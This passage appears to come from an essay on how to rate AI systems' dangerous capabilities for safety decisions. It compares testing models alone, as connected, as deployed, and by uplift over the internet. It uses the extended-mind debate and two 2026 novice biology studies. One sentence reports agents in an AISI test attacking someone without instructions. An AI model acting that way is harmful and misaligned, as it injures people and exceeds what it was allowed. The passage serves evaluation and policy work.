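Suppose that *p* is 10%, *L* is 100 and *c* is 5. If the developer can respond in time to prevent four-fifths of the harm, then *d* is 0.2 and the expected harm from waiting is 2, which is less than *c*, so waiting is better. With public weights, the developer can't delete other people's copies or add a filter to them, so *d* is 1, the expected harm is 10, and the developer should act before release. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why being unable to recall a model matters a great deal for public or stolen weights and much less for a model the developer can switch off. Even when the developer can switch the model off, some harms, such as a fast cyberattack, could be over before anyone responds.

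Apollo Research says developers should not release a system's weights openly unless an audit has shown that the risks are small enough. It also wants someone to track every copy of the most capable systems.

The usual objection to rating a system by what it could do once connected to a network is that its potential has no clear limit. Evaluators can largely solve this problem by listing which tools and kinds of access count and setting a time limit and a budget, though they may disagree about the list.

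A second objection is that almost any model would cross the threshold. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write in *AI safety is not a model property* that when testers ask whether a model can be misused, "the answer is always yes". But a threshold can require more than the possibility of misuse, such as a minimum success rate on a specific dangerous task. Some systems will fail even with generous access, as the agents in Kinniment and colleagues' 2023 experiment did on most tasks. If nearly every new model did cross such a threshold, the models might really be that dangerous, but the developer would need further thresholds to decide which ones required the most care.

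### Rating the model alone

The argument for testing in isolation starts from a different use of ratings:

1. A rating should compare models.
2. A fair comparison requires the same conditions for every model.
3. What a tool contributes is not the model's own achievement.
4. Evaluators should therefore rate models without tools or a network.

Few people defend all of this as a general rule. Trott makes a more limited argument in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, writing that it makes sense to treat a language model as complete in itself when the goal is to learn what abilities can emerge from training on large amounts of text. He also notes that many commercial models have other training and tools such as a search engine. ARC Prize, which gives every provider's model the same minimal harness, defends the demand for equal conditions.

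Ratings have uses besides comparison. A tax office, for example, wants to know whether a system can handle its clients' questions, and it may not care which model produces the answers.

A fair comparison requires testing every model under the same conditions, but those conditions can include tools. Cole and colleagues, for example, give every model in their engineering benchmark the same browser and the same stored copy of the web. The need for a fair comparison therefore supports a fixed test, but not necessarily an isolated one. The case for isolation also depends on the claim about credit.

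That claim is hard to apply because the contributions of a model and a tool often can't be separated. Suppose a model gets every six-digit sum wrong without a calculator and every one right with it. The calculator alone also answers none of the questions, because nobody enters the sums. Adding the calculator to the model raises the score from 0 to 100, but so does adding the model to the calculator, so either one can seem to deserve all the credit. Averaging the two results, a method economists call the Shapley value, gives each 50 points, but this is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't show which of them did the adding.

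### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have a related dispute over whether something outside a person's head can be part of their mind. In the 1990s, Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* that it can.

Clark and Chalmers give an example from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same job, most people would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently only because it is outside the skull. Their general principle is that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when it happens elsewhere.

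Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the notebook serves the same function for him as memory does for Inga.

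Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but they do not claim the same for every useful object. The notebook qualifies because he nearly always consults it when it is relevant, can easily get the information in it, and trusts what he finds without checking. He also accepted each entry as true when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

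Clark and Chalmers take seriously the objection that the real mind may be only what a person can take anywhere, which would make a pocket calculator an extra because a person doesn't always have it. This is very close to the case for isolated testing. They reply that the resource need only be reliably there when needed. A notebook can get lost, but brains also stop working properly when people are asleep or drunk.

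Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* begins its reply with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is using it. Their point is that being closely connected to a thinking thing does not make an object part of it. The nerves that make a muscle contract, for example, are connected to the muscle but are not part of it. They call the mistake of ignoring this difference the coupling-constitution fallacy.

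They also propose that thinking must involve states that have meaning in their own right, as a thought about a tree does, rather than only by social convention, as a stop sign does. The writing in Otto's notebook has only conventional meaning. They add that brains seem to process information quite differently from tools such as DVD players, but concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

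In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits this fallacy. (Aizawa's co-author is a different Adams, Fred.) They seem right about the Tetris example, which depends on the button doing the same job as an implant, not merely on its connection to the player. However, they also require the whole system to take responsibility for the meaning of what it does.

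Clark later applied the question to language models. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, a language model that uses passages retrieved from Clark's works to answer questions about the extended mind. They ask whether the model and its external store together form an extended cognitive or computational system.

Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, a file of notes that an agent writes, rereads and relies on is much like Otto's notebook. The live web is different because the agent has not accepted its pages in advance and ought to check them. Clark and Chalmers doubt that the internet would qualify for most people. The Otto example therefore gives some support to counting a system's memory as part of the system, which is already the usual definition, but little support to crediting the system with everything it finds online.

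Adams and Aizawa would exclude both the notes and the web. However, their test may also exclude the model, since it is disputed whether anything inside a language model has meaning in its own right. If nothing does, the model's unaided answers involve no more thinking than the calculator's, and the test can't justify drawing a line between the model and the calculator.

This dispute over credit matters less for a safety decision. If an AI system steals a company's data using a hacking program it downloaded, the harm is the same even if the program contributed most of the capability. A rating of how dangerous the system is should therefore include the program's contribution.

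### Rating the system as deployed

Narayanan and Kapoor start from what makes an output harmful:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on its context.
2. The model often can't see that context, because a malicious user can withhold it.
3. Tests and safeguards confined to the model therefore can't settle whether it is safe.
4. Evaluators should judge the system in its deployment, together with the defences around it.

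They argue directly for the first three steps. The fourth applies their view to ratings, although they write about safety, particularly misuse, rather than capability. They say that a safety question is meaningful only once a context is specified.

A phishing email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

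Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, thinks their claim is still too broad. In his view, some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and developers have to work out which are best in each case. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider work on the model itself useless.

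The model itself matters more when assessing capability than when assessing harmful intent. A model cannot detect whether an email is part of a fraud, but an evaluator can test whether the model can find a serious flaw in software. If it can, every deployment with the necessary tools potentially has that ability.

Rating the deployed system is difficult mainly because deployments change. A rating for an assistant without web access is out of date once the assistant gets a browser. A widely used model may also have thousands of deployments, most of which its developer has never seen.

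Apollo Research proposes requiring a new audit before each stage of deployment. This can work when one organisation controls the system and needs permission to change it, but not when the weights are public, because nobody has to tell the auditor about a new connection. A rating of the current deployment is therefore reliable only to the extent that somebody controls how the system is deployed next.

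Narayanan and Kapoor would supplement such ratings with tests by people outside the AI companies, who would build strong attack systems around the newest models to give defenders early warning of what attackers will be able to do. They suggest outsiders because a developer has little incentive to discover a danger it can't fix. These tests would measure something close to connected potential.

### What the system adds to the internet

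A system that explains how to pick a lock has done little harm if the same explanation is on the first page of search results. This is the idea behind rating by uplift:

1. People already have the internet and other tools.
2. The danger due to an AI system is only the danger it adds to these.
3. Evaluators should therefore rate the difference between what people can do with the system and what they can do without it.

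As a difference in success rates:

Uplift = success with the AI system and the internet − success with the internet alone

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this comparison, which they call "marginal risk". In 2024, using a framework they developed with others, they judged that openly released models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in the creation of non-consensual sexual images. The first judgment is a poor guide to current models because they are far better at cyberattacks.

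How much a model appears to add depends on what counts as already available. One framework's baseline includes existing AI models as well as other technology. But if each new model raises people's success rate by a tenth over the one before, ten models multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1<sup>10</sup>), although no single release adds much. An evaluator can measure this cumulative increase by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without any AI.

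Uplift also assumes that a person does the job with the system's help. An agent that attacks somebody without instructions, as some did in AISI's July test, is not helping anyone, so a comparison between two groups of people would not show its danger.

### Two studies of novices

Two 2026 studies measured uplift in biology, where the worry is that AI could help untrained people make a biological weapon. Both compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, but they got very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is one of the two studies.

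| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 without science backgrounds, 47 with science and programming backgrounds | 153, mostly undergraduates |
| Work | Written questions and programming tasks | Hands-on laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Measure | Correct answers | Completion of three core tasks |
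| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Internet and language models | Just over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. Each of the other 47 worked under one condition, usually on a single task. The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On a test of practical virology questions, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts using the internet.

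The novices with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues put the figure at 4.16, but that is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week randomised trial in the summer of 2025. They gave participants a laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The tasks modelled parts of producing a virus. The people judging the results did not know which participants had used AI. The internet-only group had a slightly higher completion rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

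The trial's designers expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit.

However, low statistical power probably does not explain the whole gap between the studies. If AI had raised the odds of finishing by a factor of 4.16, as it did on the benchmarks, about 23% of the AI group would have finished, or around 17 people instead of four. The trial's 95% confidence interval extends only to 2.62 times the internet-only rate, well below the 3.4-fold rise on the benchmarks.

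A more important reason is that the model can answer a written question largely by itself. Around 80% of Zhang and colleagues' AI-assisted participants reported getting direct answers to key questions, and the models often scored higher alone than with a novice. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the advice by hand. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to explain in text.

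The trial's main measure also did not count partial progress. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet-only group got through. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

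Novices may also have struggled to use the models well. On one laboratory task, the models often gave wrong details, which a beginner would find hard to spot. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The group had received four hours of general training in using language models, while some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing or prompting such models.

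An exception in the benchmark study suggests that much of the uplift came from finding information. On one set of virology tasks, every participant received the key scientific paper, and novices with AI did no better than those without it (53% against 58%). This is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. But it fits the laboratory result, since finding information is a smaller part of laboratory work than of answering questions.

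Neither study fully measures the danger. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their trial doesn't show whether AI would help someone obtain them, which Narayanan and Kapoor had called the real question about such weapons. Participants could read online forums but not post on them or message anyone, so the baseline included only part of what a network offers. Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and it could be far too low for the much stronger models of late 2026.

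### One model, released twice

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any system that succeeds at a certain dangerous task at least 50% of the time. A new model succeeds 30% of the time without tools and 60% of the time with a browser. The developer offers it as a chat assistant without tools in January and adds the browser in June.

Suppose also that people succeed 25% of the time with the internet alone, 45% with the internet and the January assistant, and 65% with the internet and the June version.

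| Basis of rating | January | June | Safeguards due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected potential | At least 60% | At least 60% | January |
| Model alone | 30% | 30% | Never |
| Deployed system | 30% | 60% | June |
| Uplift | 20 points | 40 points | Depends on a separate threshold |

Someone who rates the system by what it could do once connected to a network would require the safeguards in January, because a browser is an obvious thing to add. If the developer never added one and nobody stole the weights, users would have put up with stricter filters because of a danger that never arose.

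The rating of the model alone is the same in both months. This helps a researcher compare the model with last year's, but it gives the developer no warning about the browser. Trott's limited defence of isolated testing would not require anyone to rely on the rating for such a warning.

If the developer rates the deployed system, it can launch in January without the extra safeguards, but it has to test again and have them ready before the browser is turned on in June. Otherwise the January rating will be falsely reassuring from then on.

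The uplift figures show that the January assistant was less isolated than it looked. It couldn't open a web page, but its users could find one and paste the text into the chat. The AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial also had internet access alongside the models. An evaluator who follows Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about context would count the assistant's users as part of the January deployment, and so have reason to doubt the 30% rating. The browser in June still matters because the system can search by itself for hours, without a person pasting in each page.

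If the developer had published the weights in January, it would have had no decision to make in June. Someone else would probably have added a browser to the model within days, and the developer could not have added a filter to that copy or withdrawn it.
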